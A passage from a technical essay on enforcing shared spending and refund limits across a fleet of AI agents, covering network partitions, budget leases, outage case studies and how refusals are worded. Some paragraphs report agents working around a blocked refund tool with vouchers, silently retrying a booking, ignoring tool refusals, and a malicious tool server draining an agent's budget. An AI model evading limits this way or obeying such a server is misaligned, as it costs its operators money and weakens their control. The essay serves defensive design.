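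For agents, the equivalent of that policy change is an edit to a shared document, which may reach every instance at its next lookup. The shop should therefore stage changes to its returns policy as carefully as changes to its software. Hochstein (2025) points out in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that staging may cause new failures, because data then differs between regions. In the shop, two customers with the same complaint could get different answers for a few hours. An organisation also cannot stage events outside its control, such as a supplier's price alert or a failure at its payment provider.

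Knight's attempt to undo its update shows that rollbacks can be risky. It is safer to stop the actions first and then find out which version caused them.

### Counting strictly when activity rises

API7's gateways can either report at intervals or check the shared count on every request. The operator chooses one in advance, but a gateway could also switch between them automatically. Suppose each of the shop's two gateways may issue five refunds a minute using only its own count and must reserve any more centrally. On an ordinary day, almost no refund would have to wait. In the burst, each gateway would issue five refunds and then reserve the rest centrally. When one gateway made a reservation, the shared count would be missing at most five refunds from the other, so the overshoot could not exceed $250, provided the minute reports arrive on time.

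This works because each gateway can measure its own speed without checking the shared state. It fails if the burst is spread thinly over many counters. With the same allowance, 200 instances that each kept their own count could together exceed the limit by almost $50,000 before any of them had to check the shared state.

The central counter also sits almost idle for months and then has to handle the whole burst at once, so the shop has to size it for the burst and test it at that load. The shop's 40 updates a second are easy to handle, but a fleet a hundred times larger would send 4,000.

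### What a total cannot detect

A strict daily limit would have kept the shop's loss in the burst to $10,000, but it would still have allowed the first 200 wrong refunds, because the counter records only amounts, not whether customers were owed the money. If nobody finds the cause, the fleet can lose another $10,000 the next day.

Smaller errors may never reach the limit. Suppose a misleading sentence in the returns policy leads the fleet to issue 60 unjustified refunds a day on top of the usual 120. The day's refunds total $9,000, so no check fails, and the shop loses $3,000 a day, or $90,000 a month. The fleet would rarely reach an hourly cap of 30 either, because 180 refunds over eight hours average fewer than 23 an hour.

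To find such errors, the shop has to compare refunds with something other than a limit. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The shop can match each refund to an order and reject a second refund for that order, which would stop a loop like Knight's after its first pass. It can also track the share of complaints that end in a refund. If that share jumps from one half to three quarters on the day of a policy edit, somebody should read the edit, even if the fleet is still within its budget.

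## When the shared count cannot be reached

Suppose the shop keeps its counter in Virginia, and a gateway in Frankfurt serves 20 of the 200 instances. During a burst, the link across the Atlantic fails for ten minutes. The Frankfurt gateway can still reach the payment provider, so it can pay refunds, but it can't check how much of the $10,000 is left. It can refuse every refund, allow every refund, or pay refunds only from the amount the counter had already allotted to it.

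### A choice that every design has to make

Under the CAP theorem, a system that keeps shared data in several places can't both behave like a single up-to-date copy and answer every request during a partition. Suppose $50 is left when the link fails, and a customer asks Frankfurt for a $50 refund. If Frankfurt pays and Virginia also pays a customer $50, the total reaches $10,050, which is over the limit. But if Virginia has no customer, refusing would deny a refund that the limit allowed. Frankfurt has the same information in both cases, so no rule it follows can be right in both.

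The same reasoning applies to larger amounts. Let *R* be the budget left when the link fails, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most that Frankfurt and Virginia would each pay out before hearing from the other. Neither can see the other's demand, so on a bad day both may reach their maximum. The limit is safe only if

*m*₁ + *m*₂ ≤ *R*.

Any rule that strictly enforces the limit during a partition must therefore divide the remaining budget. Frankfurt's share, *m*₁, is zero if it fails closed and unlimited if it fails open. A budget lease fixes *m*₁ in advance.

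During the burst, the 20 instances request $100 of refunds per second. The table compares the three rules when each instance has a $200 lease. The gateway holds these leases as a single sum of $4,000.

| Frankfurt's rule | Most it can pay in ten minutes | Most it can pay in an hour | Refunds refused in an ordinary ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $60,000 | $360,000 | none |
| Fail closed | $0 | $0 | all, about 0.25 on average |
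| Spend the lease, then refuse | $4,000 | $4,000 | none |

If Frankfurt fails open, the $60,000 comes on top of whatever Virginia pays, so the fleet could pay $70,000. If Frankfurt fails closed, it refuses all 1,200 requests in the burst. Failing closed does little harm on an ordinary day, when the 20 instances issue only about 12 refunds in eight hours.

The lease runs out after 40 seconds of the burst, and the fleet stays within $10,000 because Virginia can't spend the same $4,000. On an ordinary day, no instance has to wait, because Frankfurt needs $600 for the whole day and the 180 instances in Virginia need $5,400 of the $6,000 left outside the lease.

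Banks faced this choice with cash machines. An account's balance should not fall below zero, and withdrawals are the only usual operation that can break that rule. A machine that loses contact with the bank could refuse all withdrawals, which would lose the bank business, or it can switch to a stand-in mode and pay out up to a fixed amount, say $200. If this overdraws the account, the bank finds out once the connection returns, charges a fee and expects repayment.

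Unlike a lease, the $200 has not been set aside in advance. If the shop copied the banks and gave each of the 20 instances a stand-in allowance of $200, Frankfurt could still pay out at most $4,000, but all of it could be over the limit. The advantage is that the shop would not tie up any budget while the link is working. The possible loss also grows with the number of disconnected locations. If each cash machine kept its own count, a customer who used five disconnected machines could withdraw $1,000.

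People notice when a check is missing. In August 2023, a technical fault let Bank of Ireland customers withdraw money they didn't have, up to €500 with their cards (Grantham-Philips, 2023). Stand-in limits exist to contain this effect, though the fault may not have been a lost connection. DW's *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (2023) reports that the news spread on social media and the authorities sent police. The bank warned that it would treat the withdrawals as overdrafts, which it could do because the customers had accounts with it. The shop would have to ask people to send back money it had told them was theirs.

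### How long to wait for an answer

A gateway gets no signal when a partition begins. It sends a request, gets no answer, and after a timeout has to decide without the count. If the timeout is too short, this also happens when the network is only slow.

Envoy, the open-source proxy on which PayPal built its gateway, can check each request with an outside rate-limit service. Envoy's *Rate limit (proto)* gives the default timeout as 20 milliseconds (ms), which is usually enough within one region. But if a round trip from Frankfurt to Virginia takes 100 ms, every check times out even when nothing is broken. The failure_mode_deny setting controls whether Envoy then blocks the request. Documentation for an older version on pkg.go.dev gives its default as false, which lets the traffic through. With these defaults, the shop would have no working refund limit in Frankfurt and might not notice until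 the burst.

An upgrade can also change what a timeout setting does. A timeout of zero used to make Envoy's check fail at once, but since *1.38.0 (April 23, 2026)* it makes Envoy wait indefinitely. A gateway with this setting that used to let every refund through when the counter was down could now leave every instance waiting until the counter is back. An agent's next step takes seconds anyway, so the shop could set a timeout of one or two seconds to avoid both immediate failure and an indefinite wait.

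A timeout also doesn't show whether the counter recorded the request. If the reservation arrived and only the reply was lost, $50 stays on hold for a refund that the gateway refused. The gateway should keep the reservation's number and cancel the reservation once the link works again.

### What existing systems do

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes what PayPal's engineers decided should happen to a request when each part of their gateway breaks. The gateway rejects requests if the service that makes its decisions is unavailable. It also denies a request if it can't evaluate an access rule, and holds back a prompt if it can't complete a data-protection check. If a spending rule produces an error, the gateway refuses the request if the rule is in force, but only makes a log entry if the rule is still in shadow mode. Requests still go through if the metrics service fails,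 because a gap in the measurements shouldn't stop anyone's work.

PayPal fails closed on the grounds that a rule that silently lapses during an outage isn't really a rule. However, its list doesn't cover the case where a gateway can read the spending counters but can't add to them. The gateway records the cost of a call only after the model responds, so it would be too late to refuse that call, and later checks would use a total that was too low.

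Phone companies have to decide what happens when a prepaid customer is using the network and the billing server stops answering. Under the standard that Bertz et al. set out, the billing server can choose the rule in advance, and its choice overrides any local setting. If the client gets no answer within about ten seconds, it follows one of three rules:

- **Terminate**, the default, ends the service.
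- **Continue** tries a backup server if there is one, and otherwise keeps the service running.
- **Retry and terminate** tries a backup server, and otherwise ends the service.

The third rule is looser than its name suggests. After ten seconds without an answer, the client keeps the service running and stops waiting only when the request times out, for example after 120 seconds. If the shop treated each of its 20 instances as a phone session under this rule, the instances could pay out about $11,000 in the remaining 110 seconds, far more than a phone customer could use up in that time.

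The default for one-off charges is more generous than the one for sessions. Unless the client can tell that the charge failed, it provides the service, saves the charge in storage that survives a restart, and sends it again later. By then the customer's account may be empty, so the company accepts some risk of not being paid. Bertz et al. also recommend that the client always save a refund for later if a temporary failure prevents it from going through. The shop could do the same, since a customer loses much less by waiting a day for a refund than by having an agent refuse it.

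When its rate-limit service is down, Envoy can refuse a fixed percentage of requests instead of allowing or refusing all of them. Refusing half would reduce Frankfurt's $60,000 to $30,000 if no agent retried. But refused agents may well retry, and one that keeps trying would get through in two attempts on average, so refusing a percentage slows spending but doesn't cap it.

Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)* also describes a filter, still in development, that resembles leasing. A central service assigns each proxy a share that expires. If the connection fails and the share expires, the proxy can either keep using it or switch to a preset rule. Keeping an expired share is reasonable for a rate but dangerous for a total. If Frankfurt treated an expired $4,000 lease as a new $4,000 every ten minutes, it could pay out $24,000 an hour. A proxy that starts during the failure has no share,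 and in the documentation's example it allows all production traffic until it receives one.

Google requires services that use its quota system to fail open. Google Cloud's *Rate Limiting* explains that the limits exist to prevent overload and share capacity fairly, and that most customers normally stay below them. The quota service occasionally returns errors on purpose so that no service comes to depend on it. A refund limit built on this system would therefore let some refunds through unchecked even when everything was working. Autumn's *Fail-Open Defaults* describes a similar option for billing software, in which a failed usage check returns a default answer instead of an error so that customers can keep using the product.

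Raghavan and colleagues proposed a fallback for their traffic limiters, which have no central counter. Without it, if all *N* limiters lost contact with each other, each would enforce the whole limit. Each limiter tracks how many others it can reach and lowers its limit by 1/*N* of the full limit for every one it loses. It also sets the lost limiter's last reported traffic to zero, so it doesn't subtract the same traffic twice. If the shop's instances did this and the 20 in Frankfurt lost contact with the other 180, those 20 could pay out only $1,000 in total, and the rest could pay out $9,000.

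Falling back to an equal share of the limit works for a rate but needs a correction for a total. Suppose the shop's two gateways each fall back to half the $10,000 limit when one has already paid out $7,000 and the other $1,000. The first stops at once, but the second can pay out another $4,000, bringing the total to $12,000. The gateways should instead divide the $2,000 that was left, so they must have agreed on that figure before the link failed.

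The next table applies each rule to the shop's 20 disconnected instances in a ten-minute burst. For the limiters' fallback, it assumes none of the day's budget had been spent.

| Rule when the count is unavailable | Most that Frankfurt can pay out |
|---|---|
| PayPal, spending rule in force | $0 |
| Bertz et al., terminate | $0 |
| Raghavan and colleagues, reduced limit | $1,000 |
| Bertz et al., retry and terminate | about $11,000 |
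| Envoy, refuse half | $30,000 without retries, up to $60,000 with them |
| Envoy's default, or Google Cloud's quotas | $60,000 |

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

A quota check can also fail everywhere at once without a network fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report of such a failure, which began in Service Control, a program that checks authorisation, policies and quotas for requests to Google's cloud services.

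1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. The staged release never tested it, because the policy change that triggered the code came only later. The code couldn't handle missing data, and it had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn it on gradually.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads.
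3. The database copied the change to every region within seconds, because Google manages quotas globally.
4. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that wasn't there, and crashed. It then went into a crash loop, restarting and failing again.
5. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google had built an off switch for the new check, which was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40.
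6. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, the rush of restarts delayed recovery, so engineers slowed the restarts and moved some of the load to other databases.

The incident lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes for the software company GitLab, a Google customer, according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025). Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google's cloud. The shop should therefore run the alarm for its refund counter somewhere that doesn't depend on the counter's cloud provider.

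Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts so that requests could still go through if one check failed. It also promised to spread global data in stages, leaving time to detect problems, and to put changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. Restarting programs would wait for random, increasing lengths of time. Google said its monitoring and communication systems would keep working during cloud outages.

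The outage is weak evidence about shared counts, since nothing in Google's account suggests that a total was wrong or that a partition had cut off a region. It does show that a limit depends on the program that reads the count as well as on the count itself. A storage failure can also disrupt many products at once. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an outage of nearly two and a half hours on the same day, which began when the storage behind a widely used Cloudflare database failed. If the shop lost its counter for three hours of an ordinary working day, failing closed would delay about 45 refunds, while failing open could cost $10.8 million if the burst came during those hours.

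The evidence about shared policy data is much stronger. The blank fields did so much damage because they reached every region before anyone could see their effect in the first. A count has to spread quickly to be useful in a burst, but a new policy rarely has to apply everywhere within seconds, so the shop can roll it out one gateway at a time. An emergency stop is an exception, but it can be a simple on-off switch that the shop tests regularly.

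Each gateway should also check a new policy before using it. A program given a blank limit might treat it as zero, treat it as no limit, or crash, as Google's did. PayPal's gateway keeps its last valid policy if an update fails, and won't start with an invalid one. Keeping the last valid policy would protect running gateways from a blank field, if the validation checks for one.

Google's promise to let requests through when a check fails makes sense for quotas that protect capacity, but it would be wrong for the shop, whose limit protects money.

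### Restoring the count

When the link returns, the gateways have to combine their records. Suppose the fleet had paid out $4,000 when the link failed. Virginia then pays another $1,500, and Frankfurt, which fails open, pays another $6,000. Virginia's total is now $5,500 and Frankfurt's is $10,000, but the fleet has paid out $11,500. Keeping the larger total would leave out Virginia's $1,500. The gateways need to exchange what each has spent, as in a bounded counter. If they exchange lists of refunds with their idempotency keys, they can also avoid double-counting a refund that appears on both lists.

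The ledger has to accept a spending report even if it takes the total over the limit. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its quota request, describes a normal mode in which a request larger than the remaining quota fails and the service records none of it. If Frankfurt reported its $6,000 this way while Virginia had $4,500 left, the ledger would still show $4,500 available. The fleet could then spend that too and reach $16,000. A separate mode records the whole amount and lets the remaining quota fall below zero. Each request also carries an identifier, so the gateway can safely repeat a report that got no answer.

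Some reports arrive after the day they cover has ended. If Frankfurt reconnects at 1 a.m. and the ledger charges yesterday's $6,000 to today, customers will be wrongly refused today, while yesterday's total will still appear to have stayed within the limit. The ledger should charge each refund to the day Frankfurt paid it. The phone standard supports this by recommending that a direct charge include the time of the event. It also requires clients to mark a repeated charge as a possible duplicate.

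The standard's rule for money reserved before the failure is less cautious. If the server detects a failure during a session, it returns the reserved units to the customer's account. The shop shouldn't copy this rule, for the same reason it shouldn't release an expired lease without a report.

The counter itself may also fail and be replaced by a replica. If the replica is five seconds behind, its total can omit up to $5,000 of refunds in the burst. The hourly cap of 30 refunds would reduce this to $1,500. The replica can add this maximum to its total at first, then correct the total once the gateways have reported. This may cause a few false refusals, but it prevents an overshoot.

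A counter kept only in memory loses its total when its program restarts. During the burst, the fleet would spend another $10,000 within ten seconds of each restart. If the counter crashed and restarted every minute, the shop could lose $10,000 a minute while every check appeared to work. Saving the count to disk helps, but the software must also distinguish a missing count from a count of zero. In Redis, for example, adding to a counter that doesn't exist creates one that starts at zero, so a lost total looks like a new day. The shop can create a dated record each morning and have the gateways refuse refunds if that record is missing.

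### Matching the rule to the action

The cost of failing open depends heavily on whether outages and bursts coincide, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each delayed refund costs the shop $10 in goodwill. Failing closed in Frankfurt for ten minutes on an ordinary working day costs about $2.50 on average. If a ten-minute burst happens once a year at a random time, the chance that it overlaps with a given ten-minute outage is about one in 26,000. An overlap lasts five minutes on average and costs $30,000, so failing open costs an average of just over $1 per outage.

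On these assumptions, failing open is cheaper. But the assumption that bursts and outages are unrelated is doubtful, because one faulty release could both mislead the agents and break the link to the counter. If even one outage in 1,000 coincided with a full burst, failing open would cost $60 on average. With a lease, there is no need to estimate this probability, because the lease serves Frankfurt's customers on an ordinary day and keeps the fleet within its limit during a burst.

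For other actions, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong action does, whether anyone can undo it, and what a delay costs:

| Action | Harm and reversibility | While the count is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| A model call costing a few cents | Small loss, which the provider won't return | Allow up to a fixed sum |
| A $50 refund | Moderate loss, hard to recover | Spend the lease, then save requests for later |
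| A marketing email | Nobody can unsend it, but it can wait | Hold it |
| A change to a customer record | Reversible if the old value is saved | Allow a limited number, and log each one |
| A transfer to a new bank account | Large loss, perhaps permanent | Refuse |
| Blocking a stolen payment card | Easy to reverse, and delay does the harm | Allow |

Even actions that seem harmless one at a time, such as looking up a customer's address, need a lease, because agents can repeat them millions of times during an outage. If an organisation let lookups continue without a count, and each of the 20 instances in Frankfurt read 1,000 records a second, they could read 12 million in ten minutes, and nobody can undo a leak of that size. The lease should be large enough for an ordinary day's work.

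## What happens when the limit is reached

Suppose the shop's counter is working and the burst has brought the fleet to its $10,000 limit. The refund service refuses the next request, but the 200 instances keep running. Some are waiting for the payment provider, some are halfway through a complaint, and most will respond to the refusal.

### Work in progress

A refund with a reservation should go ahead, because the count already includes its $50. Cancelling it would free very little budget, and the cancellation might arrive too late.

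A limit is harder to handle when it interrupts a task. Suppose an instance handles a complaint by cancelling a customer's $50 order and then refunding it. If the limit stops the instance between the two steps, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The instance should therefore reserve the $50 before it cancels the order, so that the order is still in place if the reservation is refused.

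An agent often can't do this for model calls, because it doesn't know how many the task will take. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a bare "budget exceeded" discards work the organisation has already paid for. If the next run starts from scratch with the same budget, a task that needs more than one budget will never finish. Granting an extra turn for a summary would raise the limit by an unknown amount, so the paper divides the ceiling *W* instead:

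(*W* − *r*) for work + *r* for winding down = *W*.

With a budget of $2.00 and *r* = $0.20, the agent stops new work at $1.80 and spends the rest on saving its results. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes an agent system that does the same with time. As a soft deadline approaches, the agent gathers its findings, and a final model call without tools turns them into a partial result. An emergency stop should be harsher, and the kill switch in *Bounded Loops* does not let the agent wind down.

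### What a refusal should contain

An agent that receives only "denied" can't tell whether to wait, change its request or call a person. A useful refusal gives the reason, the scope of the limit and the time it resets. Anthropic documents the response from its model service when an organisation reaches its monthly spend cap:

| What the caller needs to know | What the response contains |
|---|---|
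| Reason | The error code "enforced_spend_limit_reached" |
| Scope | The organisation's monthly usage threshold |
| Reset | The date and time when access resumes |
| Whether to retry soon | No "retry-after" value, which rate-limit errors can carry |

The response also has a more general error type, which ordinary rate limits share. A program that reads only this type may keep retrying for the rest of the month. tianpan.co's *The Token Budget You Cannot See Until You Hit It*, a practitioner's blog post, calls this a common mistake. OpenAI uses separate codes for an organisation's limit and a project's limit, and its *Error codes* warns that retrying won't restore access. Anthropic's gateway for its coding tool marks the refusal as one that software shouldn't retry. If a developer has exceeded several caps, the refusal names the one that resets last, because access won't return before then.

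Retries cost money even when they fail. A fleet that spends $1 a second on model calls while repeatedly requesting refunds uses up its $100 daily model budget in under two minutes. It then can't help any customers, including those who only want to know where their parcel is. The software that runs the agents should therefore withdraw the refund tool until the refund limit resets, then restore it to each instance after a different random delay.

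### How agents react

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) tested how agents respond to refusals with and without an explanation. Five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters handled simulated customer-service tasks while a program checked every tool call against written rules. The program blocked 983 calls for 620 different actions when it reported only that a call hadn't gone through, and 719 calls for 526 actions when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action 48 times, up from 34. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

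Agents could resolve some of those refusals themselves, for instance by asking the customer for confirmation, but they can't restore an exhausted budget. Explaining that the budget is exhausted can only prevent pointless retries and help the agent tell the customer what is happening.

More capable models aren't necessarily more likely to heed a refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused to return results for questions that its documents couldn't answer. Three of the six agents mostly accepted the refusals, and the share of these questions they declined to answer rose from 24% to 84%. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Guessing an answer is very different from evading a spending limit, but the result is a reason not to rely on the wording of a refusal.

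When the shop's limit blocks a refund, an agent may also turn to another tool and send a voucher or free replacement, which the refund limit doesn't count. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to stop, requires an agent to report that a necessary tool has failed. An agent doesn't pass if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete. The shop can make switching tools pointless by charging refunds, vouchers and replacements to one budget.

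*NOMOS* (2026) records a case that ended better. A customer confirmed a flight booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently retried. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer's confirmation covered only the first. The agent then passed the customer to a staff member with a summary that named the rule.

### When one workload uses up the budget

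A fleet-wide limit caps total spending but doesn't determine how the money is divided among workloads. In an example from tianpan.co, a company's internal model tests use far more tokens than usual on the 24th of the month, and on the 26th its customer chat starts failing. The tests could have waited, but nobody could stop them separately from the chat.

An outsider can also drain a budget deliberately. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied "denial-of-wallet" attacks by a malicious server that an agent already uses as a tool. The server returns a plausible answer padded with text and suggests another call. The agent's software keeps each answer in the conversation, so the model reads it again on every later call, and the provider charges for it each time. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each answer has *T*, then *N* calls process

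*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

input tokens. Thirty calls with answers of 1,000 tokens add 435,000 tokens to the bill, although the attacker sent only about 30,000.

Among the 69 attack sessions with a list price, the median cost was $0.72 and the highest was $3.40. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025. At the median price, about 140 attack sessions would use up the shop's $100 limit. The limit caps the money the shop can lose to the attack, but reaching it stops the shop's agents for the rest of the day.

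A low cap on each task slows draining but also stops legitimate work. In a test with 24 legitimate tasks, a fixed cap of $0.10 interrupted nine, and 13 succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also tried a policy that started at $0.10 and released up to $0.16 as software outside the agent confirmed progress. This policy interrupted none, and 22 succeeded. They didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra money.

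Attackers can also exploit reservations. Suppose the shop sends certain refunds to a manager and holds $50 for each while the manager decides. An outsider who files 200 false complaints that require this approval can block the whole refund budget without receiving a refund. The shop can limit the damage by capping the total on hold for approval, say at $2,000, and allowing each customer only one pending request.

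### Guaranteed shares

A budget can protect each workload by guaranteeing it a minimum and leaving the rest for whoever needs it. If group *i* has spent or reserved *xᵢ* and has a guarantee of *gᵢ*, the enforcement point allows an action only if afterwards

Σ max(*xᵢ*, *gᵢ*) ≤ *L*.

Each group counts as having used at least its guarantee, so no other group can take that money.

Suppose the shop has three groups of instances, for returns, deliveries and billing, which issue 60, 36 and 24 refunds on an ordinary day. Each group is guaranteed $2,000, and all three share the other $4,000. The table compares this arrangement with a single pool and a fixed division on two bad days. On the first, a faulty policy causes the returns group to issue a burst of refunds in the early morning. On the second, a product recall brings that group 160 justified requests.

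| Division of the $10,000 | Faulty policy: paid out by returns | Faulty policy: refused in other groups | Recall: refused in total | Recall: budget unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | $10,000 | all 60 | 20 of 220 | none |
| $2,000 guaranteed to each, $4,000 common | $6,000 | none | 40 of 220 | $1,000 |
| Fixed shares of $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 | $5,000 | none | 60 of 220 | $2,000 |

On the day of the recall, the guarantees leave $1,000 unspent, so 20 of the 40 refusals are false. The shop can reduce the number of false refusals by lowering the guarantees during the day, because the other groups need little more by late afternoon. Guarantees also reduce the load on the central counter, because a group's gateway can hold its guarantee as a budget lease and contact the counter only when it needs common money.

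A cap on each workload doesn't have the same effect. Anthropic states that its limits are maximums and don't guarantee a minimum. If two groups each had a cap of $6,000 under the $10,000 limit, either could be sure of only $4,000, and a third group with the same cap could be sure of nothing.

### Approvals that wait for a person

Peng and Wu compared four ways to handle a budget that may run out while a person is deciding, in a simulation with an approval delay of one second:

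- A **global hold** stops all transfers until the person has decided.
- **Revalidation** lets other work continue and checks the budget again after the approval.
- A **scoped hold** stops only transfers that use the same budget.
- A **reservation** sets aside the amount awaiting approval.

In the simplest test, one transfer waited for approval while 16 others used different budgets and one competed for the same budget. The global hold kept the approval valid, but none of the 16 went through during the wait. With revalidation, all 16 went through, but the competing transfer used the money and the approved transfer failed. Scoped holds and reservations kept the approval valid and let all 16 through. With the scoped hold, the system made the competing transfer wait about a second before refusing it, whereas with the reservation it refused that transfer before the approval arrived.

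A larger test had 64 clients and up to 64 teams with separate budgets, and one transfer in ten needed approval. Revalidation appears twice in the results because they tried it with a global lock and with MasuGate's separate locks:

| Method | Approvals that became invalid | Unrelated transfers completed within the second, 64 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Global hold | 0% | 0% |
| Revalidation, global lock | 100% | 13.9% |
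| Revalidation, separate locks | 100% | 18.0% |
| Scoped hold | 0% | 7.5% |
| Reservation | 0% | 12.4% |

The 100% isn't a typical rate, because the workload was designed to include competitors for the same budgets. With up to eight teams, every method except the global hold completed all the unrelated transfers in time. Peng and Wu attribute the lower figures for scoped holds and reservations at 64 teams to queues and database overhead in their prototype. Real approvals take minutes or hours. That would give unrelated work time to catch up, but competitors for the same budget would wait much longer under a scoped hold.

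This matters for a fleet-wide limit because every refund uses the same budget. A scoped hold would stop all the shop's refunds while a manager considered one of them. A reservation would set aside only $50, so it is the better choice for the shop, as long as unanswered requests expire.

### Warnings, pauses and shadow mode

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes several milder measures that PayPal uses before or instead of a complete stop. In the typical setup, a user gets an email at 90% of a limit, then is blocked and gets a second email at 100%. Responses also include the percentage of the limit used, which coding tools can display.

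Such warnings suit people, who spend slowly. In the shop's burst, the fleet passes 90% of its limit one second before it reaches 100%. With the hourly cap of 30 refunds, the warning would come about an hour before the limit, giving somebody time to act.

PayPal blocks only the models that a budget names, so a developer who has used up the budget for one model family can keep working with the others. The shop should likewise block only refunds, so that its instances can still answer questions and look up orders.

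A pause blocks a user for a fixed time and then lifts automatically. Each rule can pause the same user only once per day, week or month, depending on its window, so somebody who returns hours later isn't paused again. This is sensible for a person but gives weak protection against a fleet. If the shop paused refunds for 30 minutes at $8,000 and nobody investigated, the burst would resume afterward and use up the other $2,000 in two seconds. The shop could instead require a person to end the pause.

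PayPal's tracking is always on, but enforcement has its own switch, which administrators can set for everyone or for a single pilot group. A rule can therefore run in shadow mode, without refusing anything. Administrators can also test a draft rule against the spending already recorded in the current period. If the shop wanted to lower its limit to $8,000, a month in shadow mode would show how many justified refunds the new limit would have refused. It would reveal little about bursts unless one happened that month, and the old limit would have to stay in force during the trial.

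### Raising the limit

On the day of the recall, somebody will want to raise the limit. An extra $5,000 would be more than enough to pay every customer who was refused a refund because of the limit, but in the burst of errors it would last five seconds. The counter looks the same in both cases, so a person has to look at the refunds, and a random sample of ten is quick to check. The chance that all ten look fine is about one in 1,000 if half of the refunds are unjustified, but 35% if only a tenth are. A sample this small can therefore catch a burst of errors but may miss a modest rise.

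The person who requests a higher spending cap should not be the one who approves it. At PayPal, the administrator of a business unit can request a higher cap for its staff, up to any maximum that the platform's administrators have locked. A platform administrator decides on the request unless the platform has allowed automatic approval, and nobody may approve their own request. The approval can be tied to the exact change the administrator reviewed, so that the system detects later edits. Anthropic's gateway records who changed each cap and its values before and after the change.

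Agents should not be able to raise their own limits. Zhang and colleagues recommend that parties with fewer privileges be able to tighten a limit but not loosen it. An agent can still ask for a higher limit, but if 200 instances ask separately during a burst, the manager receives 200 requests that each look reasonable. The software should therefore combine them into one request that shows the total.

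The opposite worry is that people will raise the limit whenever the fleet reaches it, so that it no longer constrains anything. Small design choices can encourage this. For example, PayPal requires a comment with every rejection, but the paper mentions no such rule for approvals, so approving may take less effort. Docker's agent software deliberately makes it inconvenient to raise a budget. When a run exceeds its budget, the software stops it without offering to continue, and shows which setting somebody would have to edit.

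Making every increase temporary is a less drastic answer. At PayPal, users can move themselves to a tier with a larger allowance if they meet certain conditions, but the promotion expires automatically. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a similar rule for agents that pay for extra permissions from a budget. If the budget can't cover a request, it goes to the agent's owner, whose top-up works only for the approved purpose in the same task and then expires. Repeated requests also become more expensive. The price is multiplied by

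*h* = 1 + *λ* Σ 2^(−*aⱼ*/*T*),

where *aⱼ* is the time since each earlier request, including refused ones, *T* is the time after which a request counts half as much, and *λ* sets the strength of the effect. With *λ* = 0.5, three requests in quick succession make the next one cost 2.5 times as much, and after a wait of *T* the multiplier falls to 1.75.

If nobody can raise a limit, managers who fear a bad day will set it far too high from the start. The shop could let a manager who has checked a sample of refunds raise the limit by $5,000 once a day, until midnight, and require a second person for anything more. It should also count how often managers do this. If they needed the increase on 20 of the last 30 days, the shop's real limit is $15,000, and it should either accept that figure openly or find out why refunds have risen.
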